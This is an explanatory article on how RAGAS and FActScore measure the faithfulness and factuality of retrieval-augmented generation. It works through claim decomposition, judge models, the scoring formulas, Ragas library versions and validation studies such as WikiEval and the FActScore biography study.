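# RAGAS and FActScore: measuring faithfulness and factuality in retrieval-augmented generation

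## What do faithfulness and factuality mean for a system that retrieves documents?

RAGAS and FActScore both measure how much of a machine-written text a source supports, by splitting the text into small claims and checking them one at a time. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) checks an answer against the passages that the answering system looked up before writing it. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks a text against a body of knowledge that the evaluator trusts, such as Wikipedia. The choice of source matters because an answer can match the passages and still be false, or be true even if the passages don't support it. Matching the passages is usually called faithfulness, and being true is usually called factuality.

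Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching passages from a document collection and having a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, write from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and described a system that searched 21 million short pieces of Wikipedia. Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. The information in them goes out of date, and retraining is expensive. With RAG, a developer can update the document collection without changing the model (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*).

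A user asks a RAG system a question. A retriever searches the collection, which the developers have already cut into short chunks, and picks the few chunks most relevant to the question. These chunks are the context. The language model then receives the question and the context and writes the answer.

### Where errors enter

Sometimes the retriever brings back the wrong passage. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind companies use and catalogued sixteen types of error in it. When one question asked about the financing of two companies, the top-ranked chunks covered only one of them. In another case, the software had cut a document just after the sentence that named a travel firm's new online booking platform. The system received only the rest of the passage and replied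 that the source did not specify the platform. That reply was correct about the context, but the user did not get the answer, which was in the collection.

Sometimes the passage is relevant but false or out of date. Leung and colleagues left faults in the collection out of their catalogue, but in *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of outdated passages. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote questions about them. When the context contained both an outdated passage and the current one, the performance of the models they tested (open models from 2024) fell by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave today's date and the date of each document, and told the model to prefer the newest.

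Newer models still have this problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with an official source for the old position and the new one. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without any document and then incorrectly after reading the outdated one. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, a single old document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right unaided. The models almost always followed up-to-date documents, so they could use a source but mostly failed to work out whether it still applied. If they were told explicitly when the old guidance had lapsed,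 the larger models switched to the current answer nearly every time.

The remaining errors arise when the model writes its answer and adds something the context does not contain. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asked for a patient's past medical history. The correct answer was that he had been generally healthy before his symptoms began, but the system answered that he had a history of Parkinson's disease.

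### The four combinations

Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims "can be inferred from the context", even if the context is false. Factuality is the degree to which the claims are true. Evaluators can't check truth directly, so they check claims against sources instead. Lewis and colleagues asked human raters whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement. Min and colleagues similarly ask whether a chosen knowledge source supports a claim, without assuming a single global truth. Both properties therefore describe how a text relates to a source, which is picked by the retriever for faithfulness and by the evaluator for factuality.

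An answer can have either property without the other. An example is the question "Must US courts defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear law?" For four decades, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required them to. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, one of the reversals that Ahmed and colleagues cite. The documents and answers below are invented, but the law is real.

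| Combination | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | A 2024 report on *Loper Bright* | "No, the Supreme Court ended that in 2024." |
| Faithful but false | A 2015 textbook page on *Chevron* | "Yes, under *Chevron*." |
| Unfaithful but true | The same 2015 page | "No, the Supreme Court ended that in 2024." |
| Neither | The same 2015 page | "No, Congress ended that in 2010." |

The same sentence appears twice in the table, once as faithful and once as unfaithful, and only the context differs. Judging an answer's faithfulness therefore requires checking it against the context.

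Faithfulness scores also depend on the exact wording of the definition. DeepEval, another evaluation tool, counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used it to evaluate several retrieval methods, all of which scored about 0.90. When the context was removed entirely, the score rose to 0.978, since an empty context contradicts nothing. Under Es and colleagues' definition, the same answers should score close to zero, because almost no claims can be inferred from an empty context.

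The case in the third row of the table has become common. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) was among the earlier papers to separate the two properties. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that more than 70% contained material the article did not support. Some of it was true. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. But over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, so an unfaithful claim at that time was usually also false.

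Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, found a different pattern in three commercial RAG products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The products still answered those questions 74 times, and 45 of the answers were correct. The two studies do not establish a trend, because this one used trivia questions and Maynez and colleagues used news summaries. The researchers also work for one of the three vendors. Still, Maynez and colleagues had already noticed that models with more pretraining made more true additions, and today's models contain far more factual knowledge than those of 2020, so the share of additions that are true has probably risen.

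Researchers disagree about whether a true but unfaithful claim is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such claims if they make a better summary, and note that journalists' own summaries often include true background from outside the article. Do Rosario and colleagues penalise them as heavily as wrong answers, arguing that a system that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) make the verdict depend on the user. They pose the same question with the same context under two instructions, one to answer strictly from the context and the other to treat the context as possibly misleading and give the true answer. A model that always trusts the context serves only the first user. Their approach seems right, and it suggests a rough rule that the strict standard is sensible for a company's private records, since the model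 can hardly have learned them in training. The case for that standard is weaker for public facts.

### Scoring claim by claim

So far each answer has been a single sentence that can be judged faithful or not. Longer answers can rarely be judged as a whole. In short biographies that Min and colleagues had ChatGPT write in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A whole biography contained about 35 pieces of information. If each of 35 claims independently had a 98% chance of being right, the whole text would be free of error only about half the time (0.98 to the power 35 is 0.49). A strict yes-or-no verdict would fail about half of these very accurate texts and score them the same as a text that was wrong throughout. Some evaluators add a "partially supported" label, but Min and colleagues object that its meaning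 is subjective, which can lead annotators to disagree.

RAGAS and FActScore get round this in the same way. Decomposition splits the text into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Verification decides, claim by claim, whether the source supports it. The score is then the share that passes:

score = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

Suppose a system answers, "In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, by a unanimous vote." This answer splits into four claims: the Court overruled *Chevron*, it did so in 2024, the case was *Loper Bright*, and the vote was unanimous. If the source supports all but the last, the score is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and the evaluator can see which claim failed.

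The idea of scoring text by small units of content comes from research on summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it in 2004, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, to make grading more reliable. At the main evaluation conference of the time, judges estimated what percentage of a passage's meaning a summary had captured, and an earlier study had found that people agreed with their own previous estimates only 82% of the time. Nenkova and Passonneau instead compared several human summaries of the same material and marked the content they shared, in units no bigger than a clause. Four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing all said that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit received a weight of 4, while three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit received a weight of 3. A new summary's score was the total weight of the units it contained, divided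 by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

This measures whether a summary includes what people find important, not whether it is true. FActScore adopted the small unit but dropped the weights, so a wrong birthplace and a wrong middle name lower the score by the same amount.

The checking step comes from fact verification, the task of testing a written claim against a large body of text. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims, each about a single fact, by extracting information from Wikipedia and often altering it. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Given a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, they were to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking information rather than refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships. Agreement among the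 annotators was decent but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 means full agreement), even though the claims were written to be simple. The first program that Thorne and colleagues built for the task chose the right label 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Judge models, reference answers and abstention

Checking by hand is slow, and it cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Both methods therefore use a judge model, a language model that evaluates the output of the model under test. Es and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 both to extract the claims and to check them. The judge may come from the same family as the model it is judging, and language models tend to favour their own output. Do Rosario and colleagues tried to limit this bias by taking a majority vote of three judges from different companies, though the models under test still included one from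 each judge's family.

Neither method needs a reference answer, a known correct answer that someone has written or checked in advance. Es and colleagues designed RAGAS around this, because people building a RAG system usually have no such answers for their own documents. Exact match, an older measure that Lewis and colleagues used to test the original RAG system, cannot do without one. The comparisons are these:

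- RAGAS compares the claims in an answer with the context that the system retrieved.
- FActScore compares the claims in a text with a knowledge source that the evaluator chose.
- Exact match compares the answer, as a string of characters, with a reference answer.

A system can also abstain, and often should, by declining to answer or reporting that the information is not available. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the question was how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The context covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising. The system treated the missing information as a fact and answered that the company had raised no money.

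The way abstentions are scored can change how systems rank. Under plain accuracy, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero, so guessing can only help. Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer, so answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. Of the three products they compared, Google's, running on one of the company's smaller models, had the highest plain accuracy and almost never declined, but it fell behind OpenAI's once wrong answers were penalized. Do Rosario and colleagues' own product declined most often, on 11.1% of questions, although it was the only one not instructed to decline when the documents were insufficient. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved context contained the answer.

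## How does RAGAS score an answer against the retrieved text?

Es and colleagues built RAGAS from three scores. Faithfulness compares the answer with the context, answer relevance compares the answer with the question, and context relevance compares the context with the question. To compute them, a developer needs only those three texts, a judge model and, for answer relevance, a second model to help measure how similar two questions are. Some earlier methods estimated a text's reliability from the probabilities that the model had given to its own words, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not provide in 2023.

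### Faithfulness

The judge model first receives the question and the answer, but not the context, and is told to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". "Statement" is the RAGAS word for a claim. The prompt includes one worked example of the task.

The judge needs the question because a short answer can mean little without it. A developer's post on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, gives the example of the question "Does water freeze at 100 degrees?" and the answer "No". The judge turned these into the claim "Water does not freeze at 100 degrees", which it can check.

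The judge then receives the context and the full list of claims. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then decides, yes or no, whether the context supports it. The explanation comes first so that the model works through the evidence before giving a verdict. The score is

F = |V| ÷ |S|

where |S| is the number of claims and |V| is the number that the judge marked as supported.

One of the questions that Es and colleagues used in testing was "When was the Chimnabai Clock Tower completed, and who was it named after?" The context came from Wikipedia. It puts the tower in Vadodara, India, gives 1896 as the year of completion, and explains that the name honours Chimnabai I (1864–1885), the first wife of Sayajirao Gaekwad III of Baroda. Suppose a system gives this invented answer: "The tower dates from 1896 and bears the name of Chimnabai I, who had died eleven years earlier. She was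 the second wife of Sayajirao Gaekwad III, who paid for the tower." A judge might split and check it like this:

| Claim | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tower dates from 1896. | The context gives 1896 as the year of completion. | Yes |
| The tower bears the name of Chimnabai I. | The context states this. | Yes |
| Chimnabai I died eleven years before the tower's completion. | She died in 1885, and 1896 − 1885 = 11. | Yes |
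| Chimnabai I was the second wife of Sayajirao Gaekwad III. | The context describes her as his first wife. | No |
| Sayajirao Gaekwad III paid for the tower. | The context does not mention who paid. | No |

Three of the five claims pass, so F = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The claim about the eleven years passes even though it doesn't appear in the context, because a claim only has to follow from the context. The two failing claims lower the score by the same amount, although one contradicts the context and the other only goes beyond it. Under DeepEval's looser definition, only contradicted claims fail, so the same answer would score 0.8.

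### Answer relevance

Answer relevance is meant to penalize replies that are faithful but useless, such as "The tower is in Vadodara" in reply to the question about the clock tower. The judge is given only the answer and generates n questions that the answer would fit. The score depends on how similar these are to the real question.

To measure closeness, Es and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. If q is the real question and q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, then

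AR = (sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)) ÷ n

where sim is the cosine. The paper leaves n open. Ragas' *Answer Relevancy* page, part of the documentation for the software library, sets it to three by default and notes that the score can in principle fall below zero, since a cosine can be negative.

The score penalises answers that are incomplete or contain redundant material. From "The tower dates from 1896", a judge would probably generate a question about the date alone, which matches only half of the real question. From the reply about Vadodara, it would generate a question about the location. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If an answer dated the tower to 1950 and said it was named after Queen Victoria, the judge would generate almost exactly the right question, and the answer would score very well.

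Abstentions score badly because the judge can't reconstruct a question from "I don't know." AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a separate implementation that follows the library's logic, has the judge flag evasive answers and sets the score to zero if the judge flags the answer on every attempt. A system that correctly reports that its documents lack the answer therefore gets the lowest score, so a low average may come from frequent refusals as well as from rambling answers.

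### Context relevance

Es and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a short, focused context. Long prompts cost more, and language models at the time often overlooked information in the middle of a long context. To measure focus, the judge copies out the sentences of the context that could help answer the question, without changing them. The score is

CR = number of extracted sentences ÷ number of sentences in the context

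Each sentence in the context that isn't needed to answer the question lowers the score. The test data include two versions of the context about the clock tower. The short version has two sentences, and the second contains both the date and the name. It would score 0.5 if the judge extracted only that sentence, or 1 if the judge also kept the first because the second calls the tower only "it". The long version has eight full sentences. It adds the tower's architecture, its inauguration, its cost and the horse-drawn trams that stopped there, and it repeats the date and the name. It would score 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13, if the judge ignored the repeats, and 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38, if the judge included them. The short version scores higher either way, but the scores depend heavily on decisions the instructions leave to the judge.

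The instructions are also unclear about a context that covers only part of a question. They tell the judge to extract anything that could help, but to return "Insufficient Information" if the question can't be answered from the context. If the context were a single sentence that gave the tower's date but not its namesake, the judge could follow either instruction. The score would be 1 if it extracted the sentence and 0 if it returned "Insufficient Information".

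### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset in which people had judged these three qualities, so they made one and called it WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training data of their model ended. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction to each page, and then answered it with that introduction as the context. For each of the three scores, they paired the good answer or context with one that they expected to be worse:

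| Score | Expected to be better | Expected to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Answer written with the context | Answer written without it |
| Answer relevance | Ordinary answer | Answer that ChatGPT had instructions to leave incomplete |
| Context relevance | Introduction to the page | Introduction plus loosely related sentences, mostly from linked pages |

Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevance, and they settled the rest by discussion. Es and colleagues then counted how often the item the annotators preferred had the higher RAGAS score. For comparison, they had ChatGPT rate each item from 0 to 10 (direct scoring) or pick the better of the two (direct ranking). Random guessing would match the annotators' choice about half the time.

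| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Direct scoring | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct ranking | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

RAGAS did best in every column, and its 0.95 for faithfulness is about as high as the two annotators' agreement with each other. Es and colleagues attribute the lower figure for answer relevance to pairs that often differed only slightly. They found context relevance the hardest to score, because ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts. RAGAS's lead over direct scoring on context relevance is also small, at 0.70 to 0.63. That is a difference of three or four pairs out of 50, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.70 runs from 0.56 to 0.81.

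The faithfulness test was easy, which makes the result less impressive. When ChatGPT answered without the context, the questions were about events it had never read about, so it often had to guess. Asked who directed the film *Oppenheimer* and who played the lead, it named James Cameron and Tom Cruise, while the answer written from the context correctly named Christopher Nolan and Cillian Murphy. A method that checks claims against the context should easily tell those answers apart. In practice, a developer is more likely to compare two systems that have both read the context, where one answer makes a single error among ten claims. WikiEval's faithfulness pairs were not designed to test such cases, but later studies have measured agreement with people on harder material.

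It is odd, then, that direct ranking scored only 0.54 on the same pairs. The order of the answers may be part of the reason. Es and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first, but they do not report showing each pair in both orders. Direct scoring had a different problem, because a scale from 0 to 10 produces ties, which they broke at random. RAGAS clearly beat these two uses of a 2023 model, but that is weak evidence that splitting an answer into claims beats a good direct comparison, and weaker still for current models.

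A more basic limitation of comparing pairs of answers is that a judge can pick the better one even if its scores are inaccurate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts half of all unsupported claims. An answer with no supported claims would then score about 0.5 instead of 0. A fully supported answer would still score 1, so the judge would usually agree with the annotators about which of the two is better. But an answer that deserved 0.8 would score about 0.9 on average, and a developer who required at least 0.9 before releasing a system would often accept it.

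Both items in a WikiEval pair also belong to the same question, but developers usually average the score over many questions and watch whether it rises from, say, 0.82 to 0.85 after a change. WikiEval doesn't show whether such a difference is meaningful. To validate the score, people would have to check the individual claims and compare the share they accept with the share the judge accepts.

### The library in late 2026

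Most people who use RAGAS use it through Ragas, an open-source software library that has moved some way from the paper. Ragas' *Migration from v0.1 to v0.2* guide describes version 0.2 as the start of a shift from RAG systems to applications of language models in general. The project's page on the Python Package Index, Ragas' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*, lists 0.4.3 as the current release, which Ragas (2026) published in January. The main scores that involve the context are now these:

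| Score | What it measures | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the context supports | No |
| Answer relevancy | Similarity of generated questions to the real question | No |
| Context relevance | Relevance of the context to the question, rated 0, 0.5 or 1 | No |
| Response groundedness | Support for the answer in the context, rated 0, 0.5 or 1 | No |
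| Context utilization | Whether chunks useful for the system's own answer rank first | No |
| Context precision | Whether chunks useful for the reference answer rank first | Yes |
| Context recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the context supports | Yes |

The library also has scores that compare the answer itself with a reference answer, including exact match.

By version 0.1.21, Ragas no longer listed the original context relevance score, which used extracted sentences, and had context precision, context utilization and context recall instead. The name later returned for a different calculation. According to Ragas' *Metrics* reference, the judge now rates the whole context as not relevant (0), partially relevant (0.5) or fully relevant (1). This avoids the problems of counting sentences, but the middle grade covers everything from one useful sentence in a page of padding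 to a context that lacks a single detail. Response groundedness uses the same three grades for the answer. Its "partially" grade is the kind of category that Min and colleagues considered too subjective, and a developer who wants to know which claims failed still needs the faithfulness score.

Context precision measures how well the retriever ranked the chunks. The judge compares each chunk with the reference answer and marks it as useful or not. Ragas' *Context Precision* page gives the formula

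Context precision = sum of (Precision@k × vₖ) ÷ number of useful chunks

where Precision@k is the share of useful chunks among the first k, and vₖ is 1 if chunk k is useful and 0 if it is not. In the documentation's example, the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, and the retriever returns one chunk about the tower and one about the Brandenburg Gate. With the tower first, the score is 1. With the gate first, the only useful chunk is in second place, where Precision@2 is 1 ÷ 2, so the score falls to 0.5. If three chunks were useful, useless and useful in that order, the score would be (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or about 0.83.

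Useless chunks at the end of the list therefore don't lower context precision. A retriever could add ten of them after the Eiffel Tower passage and still score 1, although the original context relevance score would have dropped sharply. Context precision is a reasonable measure of ranking, but it can't replace a measure of how much irrelevant text was retrieved.

Context utilization applies the same formula but compares each chunk with the system's answer, so it needs no reference answer. The score can mislead when the system's answer is wrong. In the earlier *Chevron* example, the outdated textbook page supports the false answer, so the judge would probably count the page as useful, and the retriever would get a good score for the passage that caused the mistake.

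Context recall is the faithfulness calculation with a reference answer in place of the system's answer. The judge splits the reference answer into claims, and Ragas' *Context Recall* page defines the score as the share of them that the context supports. Context recall can detect missing passages, which context relevance was not designed to do. When Leung and colleagues' system retrieved chunks about only one of the two companies in a question, an answer about that company could have been entirely faithful, but context recall would have been about 0.5 if the reference answer had made an equal number of claims about each company. However, someone has to write the reference answers, which Es and colleagues had set out to avoid.

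### Prompts and verdicts

Faithfulness still has the same two steps and formula. The main change is the format of the verdicts. In 2023 the judge wrote its explanations and then listed a Yes or No for every claim in order, so the software had to match verdicts to claims by position. The judge now returns a structured record for each claim, with the claim repeated word for word, a reason, and a verdict of 1 or 0. According to Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* guide, the score now comes in a result object with room for an explanation, where older versions returned only a number.

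Developers can also rewrite both prompts. Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* guide estimates that a prompt suited to the subject can make a score 10–20% more accurate, but it cites no experiment. One of its sample instructions, written for a related score that uses the same kind of verification prompt, tells the judge to accept a claim only "if directly stated". If the same instruction were used for faithfulness, the judge would reject the claim that Chimnabai I died eleven years before the tower's completion, and the example answer's score would drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

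Users can also choose a judge from any major provider's models, and most of the library's examples use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Ragas' *Faithfulness* page also describes how to replace the judge with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier from Vectara, when checking claims against the context. That option appears only under an older interface, which the developers plan to remove in version 1.0. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge, the same prompts and preferably the same version of the library.

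### When an answer contains no claims

An answer such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" makes no claim about the subject of the question, so |S| may be zero and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The GitHub user aldrinjenson (2024) reported in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness* that version 0.1.3 sometimes returned "not a number" for questions outside the scope of the documents. The cause is not always a refusal. Another user, 13416157913 (2024), reported in *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error* getting the message "No statements were generated from the answer" when evaluating a sample in Chinese. The library's current page on faithfulness gives no rule for such cases.

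Developers therefore have to choose how to score answers that contain no claims, and this choice can change the average by more than the differences they are trying to measure. Suppose a system declines 20 of 100 questions with responses that contain no claims, and its other 80 answers have an average faithfulness of 0.90. The system scores 0.90 if the refusals are left out, 0.72 if they count as zero, and 0.92 if they count as fully faithful. Leaving them out seems the most sensible option, since a refusal with no claims is neither faithful nor unfaithful, but the number of refusals then needs to be reported with the average, because a system could otherwise raise its score by declining difficult questions.

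## How does FActScore score a text against a trusted source?

For a single text, FActScore is the share of claims that the knowledge source supports. Min and colleagues call the claims atomic facts.

A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over a set of prompts, excluding any the model declined to answer. Suppose a model writes two biographies and declines to write a third. The source supports 9 of the 10 claims in the first biography and 20 of the 40 in the second. The FActScore is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.70. This is higher than the share of all claims that the source supports, which is 29 out of 50, or 58%, because a short text counts as much as a long one. The score measures what Min and colleagues call factual precision, so it doesn't account for what a text leaves out.

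### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues first computed the score by hand. They chose biographies because claims about a person's life are mostly specific and objective, and they chose Wikipedia as the trusted source because it covers people well. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. Three systems wrote a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both OpenAI models from 2022, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine.

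InstructGPT drafted the list of claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. They split a drafted claim in 18% of cases and merged claims in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then searched English Wikipedia and gave each claim one of three labels:

- Supported: Wikipedia shows that the claim is correct.
- Not-supported: Wikipedia contradicts the claim or has no evidence for it.
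- Irrelevant: the claim has no place in the answer, for example because it describes someone else or depends on an earlier claim that was wrong.

Checking three biographies took about 25 minutes. The results, in percent, were these:

| System | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 |
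| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 |

The last column is the supported share divided by the share of everything except refusals. For ChatGPT this is 50.0 ÷ 85.8, or 58.3%. Irrelevant claims count in the divisor, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. If irrelevant claims were excluded, ChatGPT would have scored about 65%, and PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, about 85%.

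Under this rule, one mistake can make a text lose credit for several claims, even true ones. The annotators' instructions include a sentence that names *Always*, Steven Spielberg's 1989 film, as the actor Brad Johnson's debut. It makes three claims, about the debut, the director and the year. Johnson's debut was *Nam Angels*, so the first claim is false. The annotators were to mark the other two irrelevant, although both are true, because they describe a film that wasn't his debut.

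Scores fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's went from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI, which could look people up, still lost half its score between the same two groups. All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that the facts usually given first, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. A test made up of short answers would miss errors caused by earlier ones.

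For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reused the biography prompts but had its o3 model list the relevant claims and check them by browsing the web. When the models under test could browse too, 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 5.7% of o3's were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, the shares were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Models clearly improved a great deal after 2023, but the 3.7% isn't directly comparable to the 42% of ChatGPT's claims that failed in the human study, because OpenAI's grader could draw on the whole web and could answer "unsure" as well as true or false.

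### Three assumptions

The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues had two fact-checkers label a tenth of the data independently, which gives some evidence about the first and third assumptions. The two agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by cause:

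| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The fact has more than one interpretation | 21% |
| The claim is subjective | 21% |
| Wikipedia implies the claim without stating it | 16% |
| The verdict depends on how strict the checker is | 11% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 5% |
| Two people have similar names | 5% |
| An annotator made a mistake | 21% |

In the first four rows, the right label is debatable, and these rows make up about 70% of the disagreements. One claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He had produced a single music video, so either label is defensible. The annotators agreed on about 91% of labels, so debatable claims on which they differed make up roughly 6% of all claims. The true share of debatable claims is probably somewhat higher, because two people can give a debatable claim the same label by chance.

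The first assumption holds fairly well for biographies, but much less well for advice, opinion or other writing that mixes facts with judgements. Song, Kim and Iyyer object in *VeriScore* that FActScore does not suit most writing tasks, because it treats every claim as checkable. Their method extracts only the claims that can be checked.

Disagreements about support can't test FActScore's second assumption, that every claim is equally important. Min and colleagues took this assumption from earlier work on judging summaries, but a worked example in their own prompt for splitting text gives some reason to doubt it. The example splits a sentence about a successful producer and engineer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift into ten claims, three of which state only that Nelson, McGraw and Swift are artists. "Taylor Swift is an artist" then counts for as much as the man's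 own profession. *Beyond Precision* (2026) gives important facts more weight when measuring how much a text leaves out, but its measure of factual precision is still the share of claims that are supported, with every claim counted equally.

The third assumption looks safe for biographies. Inconsistencies in Wikipedia caused 5% of the disagreements, or about one label in 200. In one case, the text of the politician Tim Fischer's page gave 2009 as the year he became an ambassador, and the table on the same page gave 2008.

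A more serious problem is that the source may be incomplete. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and found evidence elsewhere on the web for three of them. One was about the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page did not mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked biographies written by several versions of a small Llama model, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered factual precision by about 20 points for the versions that wrote at length, and it changed the versions' ranking. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The other claims were probably mostly true.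 In an audit of 300 claims, counting only those on which both human annotators agreed, 97% of the claims accepted on the basis of web search had been accepted correctly. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if they use the same source, and a biography's score partly depends on how much the subject's Wikipedia page covers.

### The automatic estimator

Min and colleagues wanted to score 6,500 more biographies, written by 12 models and by human writers. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000, so they built an estimator that automates both steps.

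The software first cuts the text into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT with worked examples of how to split a sentence into claims. The code that Min (2023) released sends eight examples, one of which it picks for its resemblance to the sentence. Because InstructGPT receives one sentence at a time, it often returns claims that don't name their subject, such as "He was a composer."

For each claim, a retriever then finds the five most relevant passages on the subject's page in a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. Each passage is up to 256 tokens long (a little under 200 words). The human fact-checkers could search all of Wikipedia. The evidence for one claim, that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, was on the England team's page, which the retriever would not search.

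The judge model receives the person's name, the five passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?" The name lets the model identify who "he" refers to. If the model provides its probabilities for "True" and "False", the software compares them. ChatGPT did not provide them, so the software searches its reply for either word. If the reply contains neither, the released code counts the claim as supported, even if the reply is unclear, unless it finds a word such as "not" or "unknown".

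Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers, but this worked less well. For example, from the correct claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job. The answer it found, "Vice President", was also correct but did not match "architect", so the claim failed.

The last, optional step uses a second, nonparametric model, which bases its predictions on the words in retrieved passages. It hides the words of the claim one at a time and estimates how likely each is to fill its gap. If the average probability is 0.3 or less, the claim fails. The check runs only on claims that the judge has accepted, so it can only lower a score. It is useful when a judge relies on its own biases. For example, given Oboh's name and retrieved passages, the smaller of the two judges still accepted the claim that he is Nigerian. The nonparametric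 model rejected the claim because a passage described him as Canadian.

Min and colleagues estimate that their software package costs about $1 per 100 sentences to run. ChatGPT's biographies averaged eight sentences, so scoring one automatically would cost about 8 cents, compared with $4 for human scoring.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Min and colleagues tested the estimator on the biographies that people had already labelled. The judge was either ChatGPT or Inst-LLAMA, a small open model trained to follow instructions. These are the FActScores that the main variants produced:

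| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLAMA without passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Inst-LLAMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Inst-LLAMA with passages and nonparametric check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages and nonparametric check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

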